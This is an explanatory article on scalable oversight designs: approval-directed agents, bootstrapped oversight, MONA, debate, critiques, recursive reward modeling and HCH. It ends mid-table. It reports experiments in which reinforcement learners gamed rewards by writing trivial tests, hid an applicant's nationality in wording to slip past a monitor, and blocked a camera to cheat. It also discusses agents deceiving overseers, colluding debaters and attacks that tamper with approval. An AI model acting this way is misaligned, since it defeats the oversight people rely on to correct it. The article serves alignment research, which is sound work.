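# Bootstrapped oversight: using an AI agent to help judge its own actions

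## What it means to choose actions by an overseer's approval

Bootstrapped oversight is a proposed way of supervising an AI system that may become more capable than the people in charge of it. The system (the agent) proposes actions, and a person (the overseer) rates them. While rating, the overseer can ask the agent questions and rate its answers in the same way. The hope is that a person with a good assistant can supervise a slightly better assistant, and then use that one to supervise the next.

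The idea comes from Paul Christiano, who works on AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend. It grew out of a design he published in 2014 and called an approval-directed agent. Steven Byrnes (2026), in *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics*, treats that design as separate from the training methods Christiano later built around it. The separation is useful because one can ask what it would mean for an agent to act on approval before asking how to train it to do so.

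### The rule

For example, a shop owner might use an AI agent to handle her customer mail. A customer writes that a kettle arrived broken. The agent could send a refund, send a new kettle, ask for a photograph, or pass the message to the owner. For each action, it estimates the rating the owner would give if she heard the whole case and had time to think it over. If the estimates are 0.6, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.4, the agent sends a new kettle because that action has the highest estimated rating, and the owner may never see the message.

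Christiano gives the general rule in Arbital's *Approval directed agents*, an essay on a wiki for mathematics and AI alignment, where the overseer is a man named Hugh and the agent is Arthur. In symbols, the agent chooses

a* = the action *a* with the highest E[R(*a*)]

where R(*a*) is the rating, from 0 to 1, that the overseer would give action *a* after considering it at length, and E is the agent's expectation given what it knows. In one version Christiano allows the overseer a few hours of thought per action. The overseer doesn't spend those hours in most cases, because the agent is predicting what he would say.

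### Rating actions and rewarding outcomes

Suppose the shop owner had trained her agent by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with a numerical reward, and had rewarded it for keeping the number of open complaints low. The agent might learn to send replacements promptly, but it might also learn to answer every complaint with a form so tedious that customers give up. The owner would never have approved of the form, but she wasn't asked about it, and the agent is rewarded because the form reduces the number of open complaints.

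A standard reinforcement learner picks the action that maximises its immediate reward plus the expected sum of all its later rewards, so an early action can increase its total reward just by corrupting a later measurement. An approval-directed agent considers only the overseer's rating of its current action. Future consequences affect that rating only if the overseer foresees them and takes them into account.

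In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) tested a closely related idea at Google DeepMind, and they name Christiano's agents as a similar target. Their method trains an agent only on the reward for its current step, which includes an overseer's forecast of how useful the step will be. They compared it with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings, giving both agents the same supervision so that only the planning horizon differed.

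- In a coding task, a language model first wrote tests and then wrote code to pass them. Its reward for the tests covered their correctness but ignored how much of the problem they checked. The ordinary learner came to write trivial tests and poor code. The short-sighted agent earned less measured reward and did better on held-out tests.
- In a loan task, a model summarised an application with the applicant's nationality removed, then decided from the summary. The ordinary learner hid the nationality in the wording, where a monitor missed it. The short-sighted agent reached roughly the best score possible without that information.
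- In a small grid world, an agent had to push one box into a hole while a camera watched. The ordinary learner blocked the camera and pushed in two.

*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports the final rates from DeepMind's released data for a neural-network version of the grid world. The ordinary learner cheated in 91.5% of cases and behaved as intended in 7.7%. With ideal approval, the cheating rate was 0.0% and the rate of intended behavior was 99.9%.

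These are toy settings, built so that cheating would pay. They do isolate the mechanism, though, and one further experiment shows what it depends on. In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues replaced the overseer's forecast with an actual result: they let a frozen model finish the decision and scored the summary by how that went. The cheating came back. The agent learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summary, and the frozen model picked it up. A rating that waits to see what happened is a reward for outcomes under another name, which is why the rating in an approval-directed system has to come first. (Christiano's own list of things that might help an overseer includes the benefit of hindsight. This result is a reason to be careful with that item.)

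### The weaker party sets the limit

Christiano says that when an agent acts on forecast approval, the quality of its decisions is limited by whichever is lower, its own ability or the overseer's, because it takes an action only if the action looks good to both. A chess program that works this way plays the moves its overseer thinks are good, which may not actually be good.

The familiar example is Move 37, from the second game of the 2016 Go match between DeepMind's program AlphaGo and the grandmaster Lee Sedol. Top players thought the move was a blunder and understood only after the game that it was brilliant. An overseer rating it in advance would have rated it poorly. Farquhar and colleagues say that their method would find such a move difficult, if not impossible, to reach. In Go, missing such moves has no benefit, because the rules define winning perfectly. Where the measure of success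 is flawed, a move nobody understands may be brilliant or may be exploiting the flaw, and the overseer often can't tell which.

The agent is also limited by the actions it can come up with. An owner would recognise an excellent reply to an angry customer, but her judgment doesn't help if the agent never comes up with one.

An overseer might judge an agent's actions instead of doing the work himself partly because judging a plan is usually easier than producing it. Christiano gives several more reasons in his Arbital essay. The overseer's deliberation is mostly hypothetical, so one person can oversee many agents at once. He can also hypothetically spend far longer on each decision than would be worthwhile in practice, with the help of powerful computers or a staff of assistants. And he can rate small steps instead of finished decisions. For example, a chess program's overseer might judge which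 line of play to explore next, and if he judges billions of such choices well, the resulting program can play much better than he does.

All of this raises the limit on the agent's foresight but does not remove it. In Arbital's *Act based agents*, Christiano accepts that these agents have only as much foresight as their users, and that the users must be roughly the intellectual peers of their machines. He thinks "roughly" allows for a large gap, and that it would be fine if a person needed days to evaluate a decision the agent made in seconds.

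He also argues that the overseer needs to know less than one might expect. In an example from Arbital's *Abstract approval-direction*, an agent chooses between two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. The overseer has to work out which box is the better bet given the agent's evidence and time to think, but doesn't have to find out where the diamond is. The overseer's rating then leads the agent to choose the same box it would choose if it were searching for the diamond directly. Writing down a goal for the agent and rating whole futures by it would be a far larger job.

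The overseer must know as much as the agent, so a fixed human overseer eventually falls behind as the agent improves. The design therefore needs increasingly capable overseers. Arbital's *Approval-directed bootstrapping* proposes letting the overseer consult the agent while judging it.

### Rating under uncertainty: the bridge

Even a capable overseer can cause bad behaviour by rating actions in the wrong way. The agent usually has to guess what ratings the overseer would give, so the spacing between the numbers determines how it treats risk. If it knew the ratings exactly, the spacing wouldn't matter, because it would choose the highest-rated action.

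In Christiano's example, an agent can drive across a bridge that may collapse or take a detour. It puts the chance of collapse at 1% and believes that the overseer knows for certain whether the bridge will hold. Suppose the overseer gives 1 to whichever action is in fact best and 0 to the other. Crossing is best if the bridge holds, so its expected rating is 0.99, and the agent drives across. The overseer meant to reward good choices, but he gives the same 0 to a fatal crossing as to a detour that wastes half an hour.

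One fix is to let the ratings reflect how good or bad each result would be. Christiano gives no figures for this, so the second pair of rows below uses illustrative ones, which go outside his 0 to 1 scale to make the point clear.

| Rating scheme | Action | If the bridge holds (99%) | If it collapses (1%) | Expected rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for the best action, 0 otherwise | Cross | 1 | 0 | 0.99 |
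| | Detour | 0 | 1 | 0.01 |
| Ratings follow the stakes | Cross | 1 | −1000 | about −9 |
| | Detour | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Under the second scheme the agent takes the detour. It would cross only if it estimated the chance of collapse at below about 1 in 10,000, whereas under the first scheme it would cross at anything below 1 in 2. The large negative number is just a convenience, since the scores can be rescaled to run from 0 to 1. A collapse then gets 0, a safe crossing gets 1, and the detour gets about 0.9999, which still beats the expected score of 0.99 for crossing.

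The other fix is for the overseer to rate the decision by what the agent had reason to believe. The overseer then gives crossing a high rating only if the agent knew the bridge was safe, and gives a lucky crossing a low one. Christiano thinks the overseer should probably use both fixes. He notes that this is easier if the overseer understands what the agent is thinking and which possibilities it is considering.

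### What the design is supposed to gain

The first advantage Christiano claims is that nobody has to settle the agent's goal in advance. An agent with a fixed goal has reason to protect it, even from designers who discover that they specified it badly. An approval-directed agent instead does what the overseer would approve of in each situation, including unforeseen ones and decisions about changing its own design. If the overseer would rate "shut down" above "keep working", the agent shuts down, even when it expects that it could serve the overseer better by continuing.

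The second is that mistakes should be mild. Suppose the shop owner is tired and apathetic, and her ratings are superficial. Her agent then does half-hearted work, but it doesn't pursue a distorted version of her wishes against her, and she will probably notice the sloppy letters. In the Arbital essay on act-based agents, Christiano describes the right behaviour as the centre of a wide crater of behaviour that is good enough. An agent with even a poor model of what people want has reason to ask them and not manipulate them, and if it does both, it can recover from most other errors.

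Experiments give this some support. When Farquhar and colleagues added random noise to the approval signal in the grid world, the most short-sighted agents tended to fail at the task rather than start cheating. Heath replaced ideal approval with a learned model of it, and his best version of that model produced no observed cheating but only 11.9% intended behaviour. I hesitate to call this graceful failure because that run had only 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and an agent that has barely learned the task has had little chance to learn to cheat at it.

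Errors are not always mild, and Christiano lists some exceptions. An overseer might deliberately approve of actions that conceal a mistake in his ratings, and the mistake could then go unnoticed for longer. Or the designers might train the agent to follow the wrong overseer, for instance because someone else can enter ratings into its training data. That person would have a strong incentive to approve of actions that look reasonable to the real overseer, who would otherwise notice and fix the fault. A careless rating is also more dangerous when the agent considers many possible actions, because it is more likely to find a bad one that the overseer would overrate.

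### Is approval just another goal?

That last worry leads to the main dispute about the design, which is whether choosing actions by approval is any safer than pursuing another goal. An agent that scores every option and takes the highest is doing what goal-directed agents do, with approval as its goal.

In *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior*, Rohin Shah, later the senior author of *MONA*, discusses what counts as a goal. He compares two programs that play noughts and crosses perfectly, one by searching for winning moves and the other by reading them from a table. If the rules are reversed so that three in a row loses, the first program still plays perfectly but the second plays badly. On this view, an agent has a goal if the goal predicts what it will do in new circumstances. A commenter objected that approval-directed agents clearly meet this standard, since "do what this other agent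 likes" is a goal like any other. Shah came to agree that he should stop calling such agents "not goal-directed", but he still saw a meaningful difference between an agent with its own aims and one with somebody else's.

Whether to call approval a goal may not be worth much argument. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, examine attempts to detect goals from a model's behaviour and internal states, and conclude that no objective measurement is possible. An agent's incentives are easier to identify. Farquhar and colleagues prove that, under their training objective, an agent has an incentive to influence only its present situation and present rating, whereas an ordinary reinforcement learner also has an incentive to influence later ones. So if approval is a goal, it is a short-range one, and it gives the agent no reason to gather power for later use.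 The agent still has a reason to make the overseer overrate its current action, and the proof does not rule out long-range aims that a model acquires outside this training.

In his own reply, Christiano grants that an agent might pursue goals internally, for example by running a calculation because it will help predict the overseer's ratings. He proposes making the internal steps approval-directed as well, so that the agent runs the calculation because the overseer would rate running it highly. An agent that maximises approval might also search for actions the overseer overrates, but an agent built this way wouldn't begin the search, because the overseer would give searching a low rating.

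Choosing every action by the overseer's approval leads to a regress, because a computer has to move numbers between registers even to decide whether the overseer would approve of moving one. Christiano answers that at the lowest level the machine just follows instructions and simple heuristics, which somebody chose because they lead to approved behaviour, and that the same is true of goal-directed programs.

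In his later Arbital essay, he describes two ways to organise the levels above that. Designers could choose every internal decision for its effect on the rating of the final action, or they could give each internal decision its own rating function. He prefers the second where it is feasible, but warns that the system may revert to the first if the separate ratings are too crude. He thinks even the first is tolerable, because a confused internal notion of a goal could do damage only during a single action, and a bad action would still score badly. He also notes the objection that the design only hides the hard problems inside the agent or in the definition of approval.

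The objection has some force, because an overseer can misjudge an internal step as easily as an action, perhaps more easily if he can't follow what the step is for. Christiano said that probably the most important question to follow up was whether anyone can build an intelligent approval-directed agent without goal-directed behaviour inside it. He guessed at the time that the answer would depend on how AI developed.

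## How the overseer consults the agent while judging it

An overseer who can't tell what an action is for could ask the agent that proposed it, which is often the best-informed source. In the Arbital essay on approval-directed agents, Christiano mentions several ways an agent could help strengthen its own oversight. It could advise on how to define a better overseer, advise the present overseer during rating, or act as overseer for a more powerful successor. Bootstrapped oversight relies on the second of these.

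### The recursive step

The agent proposes an action *a*. The rating of *a* is the one the overseer would give if the system asked him to rate *a* instead of carrying it out. While deciding on a rating, he can ask the agent questions. Each reply is also an action that the agent chooses, so it is rated in the same way. The agent gives the reply it expects the overseer to rate highest, and he can consult the agent about that reply too.

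In symbols, the rating is

r(*a*) = H("rate *a*"; A)

where H is the overseer's answer to the request in quotation marks, given access to the agent A. When the overseer asks a question *q*, the agent replies with

A(*q*) = the reply *x* with the highest E[r(*x*)]

and r(*x*) is again H("rate *x* as a reply to *q*"; A).

The ratings and the agent's replies depend on each other. Programmers often write recursive definitions like this. For example, a function that counts the files in a folder can call itself on every subfolder, so a few lines of code cover folders nested to any depth. In the same way, these two lines define every rating at every level before the agent takes its first action, so nobody has to write separate rules for rating answers and for rating answers about answers.

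The file-counting function stops because some folders contain no other folders. But an overseer can always ask another question, so a real system needs a stopping rule, such as allowing fewer consultations at each successive level. Without one, two quite different ways of answering might both satisfy the equations.

The words "instead of" in the definition mean that the overseer rates an action as if it had not happened. Suppose an action would break into his computer and make it record a rating of 1. If he rated the action afterwards, it would get its 1. Under the definition, his computer still works when he reads a description of the attack, and he gives it a low rating. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, use a similar separation in reinforcement learning by collecting approval separately from the action the agent carries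 out. They show that, for one natural class of ways to corrupt feedback, the agent's incentives stay aligned both at the end of training and at each update. The separation doesn't help if just reading the description misleads the overseer.

### A database change, two levels down

Suppose a company's database stores the customer's address with every order, so a customer who has ordered forty times has forty copies of her address on file. The agent proposes moving addresses into a separate table with one entry per customer. The overseer, an engineer, has an hour to rate the proposal and can consult the agent three times.

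The engineer first asks what would happen if the change went ahead. The agent answers that the database would shrink by a third and that two programs would need small edits. She asks whether there is a better way to save the same space, and the agent suggests keeping the old copies for a month so that the company can undo the change. Then she asks for the most serious flaw in the plan. The agent answers that the invoice program looks up the address whenever someone opens an invoice, so if a customer moves, all their old invoices will show the new address. The engineer had been leaning towards a rating of 0.8, but after this answer she gives 0.2.

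Before the engineer relies on the answer about invoices, she needs a reason to believe it. The agent chose that answer because it expected her to rate it highly, and she would again have an hour and three consultations to rate it. She could ask what would follow if she accepted the answer, whether the plan has a worse flaw that the answer leaves out, and whether the answer contains a mistake. The agent might reply to the last question that there is no mistake, and point to the line of code that fetches the address. In this example the consultations stop there, so she rates that reply without the agent's help, by reading the line and checking that it does what the agent claims.

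| Level | What the engineer judges | Judgments | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | The database change | 1 | 1 |
| One level down | The replies to her three questions | 3 | 3 |
| Two levels down | The replies to three questions about each of those | 9 | 9 |
| Total | | 13 | 13 |

So the engineer spends one hour on a verdict that would take her 13 hours if she made every judgment behind it herself. She rarely has to do the other 12 hours of work, because the agent predicts those judgments. The verdict is only as good as the predictions, which the agent has to learn from the cases she actually judges.

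The ratings also affect what the agent proposes. If it predicts the 0.2 rating, it won't propose the change in that form. It might instead propose saving a permanent copy of the address on each invoice before moving the rest, because it expects the engineer to rate that higher.

The engineer needs all three of her questions. Asking about consequences gives her facts she couldn't collect in an hour. Asking about alternatives gives her something to compare the proposal with. Christiano has written that comparing two actions feels much easier than scoring one, because a rater often has no absolute sense of how good an option is. Asking about flaws protects her from a proposal designed to please. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, warn that if people don't check a model's work carefully, it may learn to give answers that look good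 but are systematically flawed.

The method assumes that judging a reply is easier than judging the proposal it is about. Saunders and colleagues give the example of a software bug, which is easier to verify than to find. Likewise, the engineer might have needed days to discover the invoice problem but can confirm it in minutes. If the agent had answered "this change will make the code harder to maintain over five years", the reply would have been about as hard for her to judge as the original plan, and another level of consultation would have helped her little.

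### Why the agent might criticise its own proposal

When asked for flaws in its own plan, an approval-directed agent doesn't have a human employee's reasons to hold back, at least if its training has worked. The employee would want the plan to go ahead, and her reputation would depend on it. The agent is as short-sighted in its advice as in its other actions, so when it answers the engineer's question, it gains nothing if the database change goes ahead.

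*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes a similar arrangement. In the basic design, two AI agents argue before a human judge, who picks the winner. In a variant, the judge scores each statement as if a separate agent had made it, so the agent making a later statement has no reason to defend an earlier lie.

The agent is also likely to know more about its plan than any other adviser. Saunders and colleagues trained one model both to answer questions and to criticise answers, so that the critic would be no less capable than the author. They expected the critic to know about any mistake that the model "knew about" when answering. But the critic may not mention the mistake, as their measurements suggest that large models have relevant knowledge that they don't express in their critiques.

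A short-sighted agent still has a reason to tell the engineer what she will rate highly. If she rates a report of a small flaw she can confirm above a report of a serious flaw she can't follow, the agent will report the small one. More consultations may help, since she can ask whether the agent has left out something worse, but only if she can eventually judge the answer.

The argument also fails if the agent cares about more than its current answer. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) describes several ways this could go wrong. Instances of a model that each care about the final decision might compete to control it. A model trained to imitate the person it advises might give her simpler, less useful advice, because that would make her easier to predict.

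### Adding a second model

The overseer could put her questions to a different model. The designers can reward that model specifically for finding faults, and it may detect mistakes that the first model tends to make. But it may have less information about the proposal, or be too weak to criticise it well. Irving and colleagues say that a much stronger debater may be able to tell lies that its opponent can't refute. They suggest using the same trained network on both sides, and perhaps letting each side read the other's internal activity from earlier turns. They think access to this activity would make deliberate lies trivial to discover, although the debater reading it might still be unable to refute them.

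Christiano describes a six-step version with two learning programs in *Concrete approval-directed agents*, another of his Arbital essays. Program A proposes actions, and program B can challenge them. Scores range from −1 to 1. In this essay, he calls the overseer an operator.

1. The system asks A for an action. With probability 99%, it carries out the action and moves on to the next one.
2. With the remaining 1% probability, it asks B whether to challenge the action. If B answers 0, the system gives B a payoff of 0 and carries out the action.
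3. If B answers 1, the system notifies the operator and asks her to score both the action and the challenge.
4. The operator can start as many further agents as she likes to search for faults in the action and weigh them up. They follow the same six steps, except that they never skip step 2, so B can challenge anything they propose.
5. She gives A a payoff of 1 or −1 according to whether the action seems like a good proposal, and gives B a payoff of 1 or −1 according to whether the challenge was appropriate.
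6. The system goes back to step 1 without carrying out the action, and asks A for a new one.

Under these payoffs, if B thinks the operator will find a challenge appropriate with probability *q*, its expected payoff from challenging is *q* − (1 − *q*), or 2*q* − 1. Staying silent has a payoff of 0, so B should challenge whenever *q* is above one half. If the system took 10,000 actions, B would see about 100. If B challenged a twentieth of those, the operator would see about five.

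A doesn't gain by avoiding review, because both programs learn only from scored cases and so choose as if their choices will be scored. A therefore tries to propose the action that would do best if the operator examined it, even though she will examine very few. The procedure also follows the "instead of" in the definition of the rating, because the system never carries out an action the operator has just reviewed, but gets a new one from A.

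The further agents in step 4 make the procedure recursive. In the database example the consultations stopped at a fixed depth, but here a line of inquiry can end when B does not object to a further agent's proposal, so the operator spends more time on disputed claims. Christiano also lets the operator consult other agents before the procedure begins, for example to find software faults that A could use to interfere with the scoring.

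Christiano named several conditions that would have to hold. The AI systems must be nearly as good at explaining their choices as at making them. This is hard in some fields. In his example, it is much easier to train a drone on how well it flies than to train it to explain each movement of its controls. The operator must also be able to use the further agents to judge an explanation as well as if she were as smart as they are. Christiano needs this to hold in a stronger sense than the trivial one in which a person with an AI system is as smart as the system, because the operator has to train these advisers using only her own judgment, with no outside source of right answers.

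Finally, the learners must not be able to undermine the scoring. If A tries to deceive the operator, B or another agent may be able to rebut it. But a threat to the operator, or an attack that makes her computer register approval without consulting B, might leave no chance for a rebuttal. The operator can correct weaknesses that she finds by running the procedure, but some kinds of failure are unacceptable even if they happen only a few times.

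In an earlier version, the operator would pass everything from A or B through a slightly less intelligent program, C, before reading it. Christiano had hoped that C's limited intelligence would make the arrangement safer. He later removed C because he realised that A and B might implicitly communicate with it, so its limits didn't guarantee much, and that B or another agent could do the same job. He wrote that the episode might be "a bad omen of surprises to come".

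### Other ways to arrange the consultation

Several later proposals use an AI system to help a person judge AI systems, but they differ in who speaks and what they reward. Hubinger uses Amp(M) to mean a human who answers questions with access to a model M, which is the same as the assisted overseer. In his terms, bootstrapped oversight is closest to approval-based amplification, where the designers train M to maximise the approval of Amp(M).

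| Form | Who speaks | Who judges | What earns a reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval-based amplification | The agent, which proposes and then answers questions | The overseer, with the agent's help | A high rating for each proposal or answer |
| Imitative amplification | The agent, which answers the overseer's questions while she solves the task | In the simplest form nobody, since a program measures the match | Giving the answer the assisted overseer gave |
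| Recursive reward modeling | An earlier agent, which reports on a newer agent's work | The user, with the earlier agent's help | A high score from a model trained on the user's judgments of outcomes |
| Debate | Two agents, which argue against each other | A person who reads the exchange | Winning |
| Critique | A model, which points out flaws in an answer | A person who reads the answer and the critique | In the simplest training, matching critiques that people wrote |

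**Imitative amplification.** The engineer would design the database change herself while the agent answered her questions, and the agent would learn to produce the same design. In the limit, this leads to HCH, a tree of humans consulting one another. Because the agent isn't rewarded for impressing her, it has less reason to deceive her. But it can't learn a design that she and her helpers would never have thought of.

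Approval-based amplification can reward such a design, as long as the engineer recognises its merits when she sees it. Hubinger points out that it directly rewards the agent for fooling her into approving a bad one, too. He finds its limit harder to analyse than HCH, because the tree contains both humans and models trained to win approval, and some of those models may have learned to exploit the ratings. He says the limit could be HCH again if the engineer instead rated each proposal by its distance from what she would have done before seeing it. That would presumably give up the ideas she couldn't have had herself.

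*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) describes **recursive reward modeling**, in which a user trains a series of agents, each of which helps evaluate the next. In one example, the user wants an agent that writes fantasy novels but doesn't have time to read every draft. Other agents summarise the plot, check the grammar, follow how the characters develop and assess the flow of the prose. The user trains these assistants in the same way, on tasks simpler than writing a novel.

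The user has to divide the evaluation among assistants without missing anything important. For example, if no assistant checks whether a novel is original, the agent writing it may optimise that aspect in some arbitrary direction. Leike and colleagues suggest having one agent propose the division and another point out what the division omits.

The main difference from approval-based amplification is that the user can judge outcomes, and the agent can plan over many steps to achieve them. Hubinger notes that such an agent can learn long-term strategies that short-term approval wouldn't reward. The drawback is that the agent regains the incentive to take an early action for the sake of a later reward.

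In **debate**, proposed by Irving and colleagues, two agents argue against each other and a person judges which gave the most useful true information. In their example, the judge asks where to go on holiday. One agent, Alice, says Alaska, and the other, Bob, says Bali. The judge may prefer Bali until Alice points out that his passport won't arrive in time. Bob answers that expedited passport service takes only two weeks. The judge now knows enough to choose Bali, without having heard everything that could be said about either place.

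A debate over the database change would therefore follow a single path through the thirteen judgments in the table above. The judge would hear about the change, one objection, and one reply, with the debaters choosing the objection and the reply. This saves the judge a great deal of time, but it relies on the debaters to pick the points that matter most. Irving and colleagues base their hopes on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) proves the related result that, for questions a suitable debate protocol can decide, the debater arguing for the correct answer can expect a higher payoff, even with limited computing time.

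A debater wants to win, so it has a stronger reason to attack the other side's proposal than an adviser that only wants a good rating for its answer. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both debaters when both seem honest, but feared the two might collude on consistent-sounding lies. They therefore kept the game zero-sum, so that one side's gain is the other's loss. Christiano's two-learner procedure doesn't have to be zero-sum, because the operator could in principle give both A and B a payoff of 1 if she thought the action was good and the challenge was still worth making. B gains nothing by staying silent about a fault, which gives some protection against collusion, but A and B might both benefit from an argument that impresses the operator.

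Rewarding debaters for winning also has drawbacks. Hubinger says some true positions may be harder to defend than false ones, perhaps because they have more parts to attack. A debater who is losing may gamble on a misleading argument, because a narrow defeat counts the same as a heavy one. Irving and colleagues suggest the judge could give one side a score between −1 and 1 and the other side its negative, so that debaters have no reason to take a gamble that lowers their expected score.

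Saunders and colleagues studied critiques, in which the overseer in effect consults a model once about an answer's flaws. In one example, a model summarised a story's setting as a medieval kingdom, and the critique pointed out that the setting was a video game. The model learned from critiques that people had written, so it received no reward for changing the reader's mind. People also judged whether the model's own critiques were valid and helpful. As a next step, Saunders and colleagues propose assisting people with those judgments too, using "critiquers of critiquers", which would begin the recursion.

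In bootstrapped oversight, the overseer rates each of the agent's answers separately. Irving and colleagues say that judging a single statement may be much harder than judging a whole debate. They compare the judge to an amateur watching two professionals play Go, who can count the score and see who won but often can't tell which moves were mistakes, even after the game is over. Separate ratings free the agent from defending its earlier proposals, but they are useful only if the overseer, with the agent's help, can tell a good answer from a bad one.

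## The ideal case: an overseer with unlimited time to deliberate

The engineer in the database example had an hour and three consultations to reach her verdict. With a year and ten thousand consultations, she would presumably judge better. Christiano imagines an overseer with no such limits to describe what bootstrapped oversight aims at. He first used this approach in 2012, two years before he proposed approval-directed agents, when he was looking for a precise way to state a goal for a powerful AI.

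### An emulated person decides what is good

The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term "indirect normativity" to mean specifying what is good by describing how to find out. For example, Arbital's *Indirect decision theory* defines the value of a possible world as how good its author would judge that world to be after an idealised process of reflection, but it doesn't say what the process is. *A formalization of indirect normativity* (Christiano, 2012) specifies such a process as a computation in two parts.

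The first part, H, is a mathematical model of one person's brain. A program would find H by searching for a model that fits scans of that brain. The second part, T, is an ideal computer with unlimited speed and memory. H can run any program on T and has no time limit. In the end H enters a number, and the AI's goal is to make that number as high as possible.

An AI could affect the result even though the computation takes no input from the real world, because H has enough computing power to simulate whole worlds, including the AI and its reasoning, and can choose the number according to what the AI does there. Christiano discussed this under *Formalizing value extrapolation*, the post in which he announced the proposal, and suggested that the emulated people could use the number to encourage the AI to replace itself with a different sort of agent.

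The AI doesn't have to run any of this. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* (2023) compares the definition to "the number of primes below 2^(2^100)", which is easy to define and very hard to compute exactly. People still know a lot about it, for instance that it is larger than a million. Similarly, an AI might be confident that H would object to torture, and so avoid it, long before it could work out H's final answer.

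One commenter on the 2012 post doubted that the AI could work out even that much. Suppose the designers replace the brain scans with a cryptographic hash, a short scrambled code from which nobody can feasibly recover the data. They then tell T to recover the scans by trying every possibility, which an unlimited computer can do. The definition still picks out the same person and values, and anyone who knows whose brain it is still expects H to condemn torture. But an AI that has only the formal definition can't reach that conclusion, and ordinary scans might be nearly as hard for an AI with limited computing power to interpret. Christiano had suggested that the AI could use the models people have of one another, or ask people directly. The commenter replied that nobody knows how to express a word like "torture" in the formal terms the AI would start from. Years later Christiano raised the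 same basic concern about the 2012 definition, that an AI able to acquire power might not be able to reason about anything so abstract.

The designers also have to make many choices before H starts work. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* gives the example of hunger. Hungry people think less clearly and are less charitable, which is a reason to leave hunger out of the model. But experiencing hunger may be part of why people care about others who suffer. Over centuries of reflection, a small choice like this could greatly change the answer, so the designers would be making moral decisions that they believed were technical.

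Christiano wrote that the definition was, to his knowledge, the first precisely specified goal that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences. He also wrote that it was not an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI, and he did not propose building it.

### Considered judgment

Christiano's next definition replaces one very long life with unlimited consultation, because the answer to a hard question usually depends on the answers to many others. For example, how long a flight will take depends on the weather, the crew's competence and the congestion at the destination, and the crew's competence depends on each of its members. A person could estimate the flight time better if she could first learn the right answer to every related question she could think of.

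Suppose a person receives a question Q and has a few days to answer it. She can write programs, run experiments and talk to friends. She can also ask an oracle, J, any question and get an immediate answer. Christiano writes R[Q; J] for the answer she gives, and R[J] for the set of answers she would give to all possible questions with J's help. R[J] is meant to improve on J, because she can check J's answers against one another and correct them.

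J is her considered judgment when

J = R[J]

In other words, J is a fixed point of this kind of reflection, because it already gives the answers she would reach after several days of consulting J.

It isn't obvious that such a J exists. Suppose that, for one yes-or-no question, the person always asks J the same question and then gives the opposite answer. No definite answer from J can match hers, so none satisfies the equation. But J can answer at random. If J answers yes with probability *p*, she answers yes with probability 1 − *p*, and these probabilities are equal when *p* is one half.

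Christiano points out that a randomised solution always exists, by Brouwer's fixed point theorem. The theorem concerns continuous maps, in which a small change in the input makes only a small change in the output. Any continuous map from a disc to itself, or from a similar solid shape in more dimensions, leaves at least one point where it was. The argument for considered judgment runs as follows:

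1. Christiano limits questions and answers to computer files of at most one gigabyte, so there are finitely many of each.
2. A randomised J is therefore a finite, though enormous, list of probabilities, one for each answer to each question. All the possible lists together form a solid shape of the kind the theorem requires.
3. R turns each list into another list. The person can consult J only finitely many times in a few days, so a small change in J's probabilities makes only a small change in hers, and R is continuous.
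4. By the theorem, at least one list stays the same when R acts on it.

The theorem guarantees a solution, but the solution may not be unique or good. That depends on how the person uses the oracle, and Christiano's clearest example is chess.

Suppose the question is whether White can force a win from a given position. Each question includes a count of the moves left, and the game is a draw if the count reaches zero, so it can't go on forever. If the game is over, the person reads the result from the board. Otherwise she lists the legal moves and asks J about each position they lead to, with the count lowered by one. If it is White's turn, she answers yes if at least one of J's replies is yes, and if it is Black's turn, she answers yes only if all of them are.

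When the counter is at zero, she doesn't consult J, so her answer is right. Because J = R[J], J's answer is right too. With one move left, she relies only on J's answers about positions with no moves left. Those are right, so her answer and J's are right again. The same reasoning extends to two moves, three moves, and any larger number. Her considered judgment about chess is therefore perfect, although she never looks more than one move ahead. The argument also shows that J = R[J] has only one solution for these questions.

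Few questions divide up as neatly as chess, but Christiano lists other ways to use the oracle. If the person can reliably tell which of two designs is better, she can use J to find the best of all possible designs. She can search for flaws in an argument in the same way, or ask which method to use before she starts. She can also carry out a very long calculation by doing one step, writing down the intermediate result, and asking J for the result of the rest.

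The oracle doesn't supply facts that nobody has collected. For example, it can't give the overseer the exact mass of Mars unless the answer follows from what she knows or could find out in a few days. Christiano doubts that this limit matters when the question is what a machine should do, since the right answer may be to run an experiment.

A more serious doubt is whether the person can use so much help. A four-year-old's considered judgment about political economy would probably be no better than the first thing he said. He would also play terrible chess, because he wouldn't think to work through the moves. Christiano thinks adults may have crossed a threshold that a small child has not, because they know to ask questions such as "How should I approach this?" and have time to use the answers. The threshold seems clear in chess, but the evidence is much weaker in politics or ethics, where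 an adult may be missing some question that would seem obvious to a wiser person. Even so, Christiano thinks the person's considered judgment would probably be much wiser than she is.

### HCH and the versions one could build

Christiano later gave the same idea a shorter definition and a name, HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH". Hugh has a machine that answers any question exactly as Hugh would answer it if he had the machine. So he can consult a copy of himself, who can consult a copy of himself, and so on without end. If J stands for the machine, the definition is again J = R[J].

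Nobody can build a perfect copy of Hugh, so Christiano also defines versions that use an actual AI system. In HCH with a predictor P, the machine's answer is P's prediction of what Hugh would say after consulting that same machine. In max-HCH with a learner A, the machine's answer is the one A chooses when it tries to get the highest score from Hugh, who can consult the same machine while scoring. (A third version uses the prices in a prediction market.)

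Bootstrapped oversight is max-HCH. Substituting the overseer's rating into the earlier formula for the agent's reply to a question *q* gives

A(*q*) = the reply *x* with the highest E[H("rate *x* as a reply to *q*"; A)]

which is the definition of max-HCH in symbols. An action is just the agent's reply to the question "What should I do next?"

| System | Where an answer comes from | What the overseer produces |
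|---|---|---|
| HCH | A perfect imitation of the overseer with the same system to consult | The answer |
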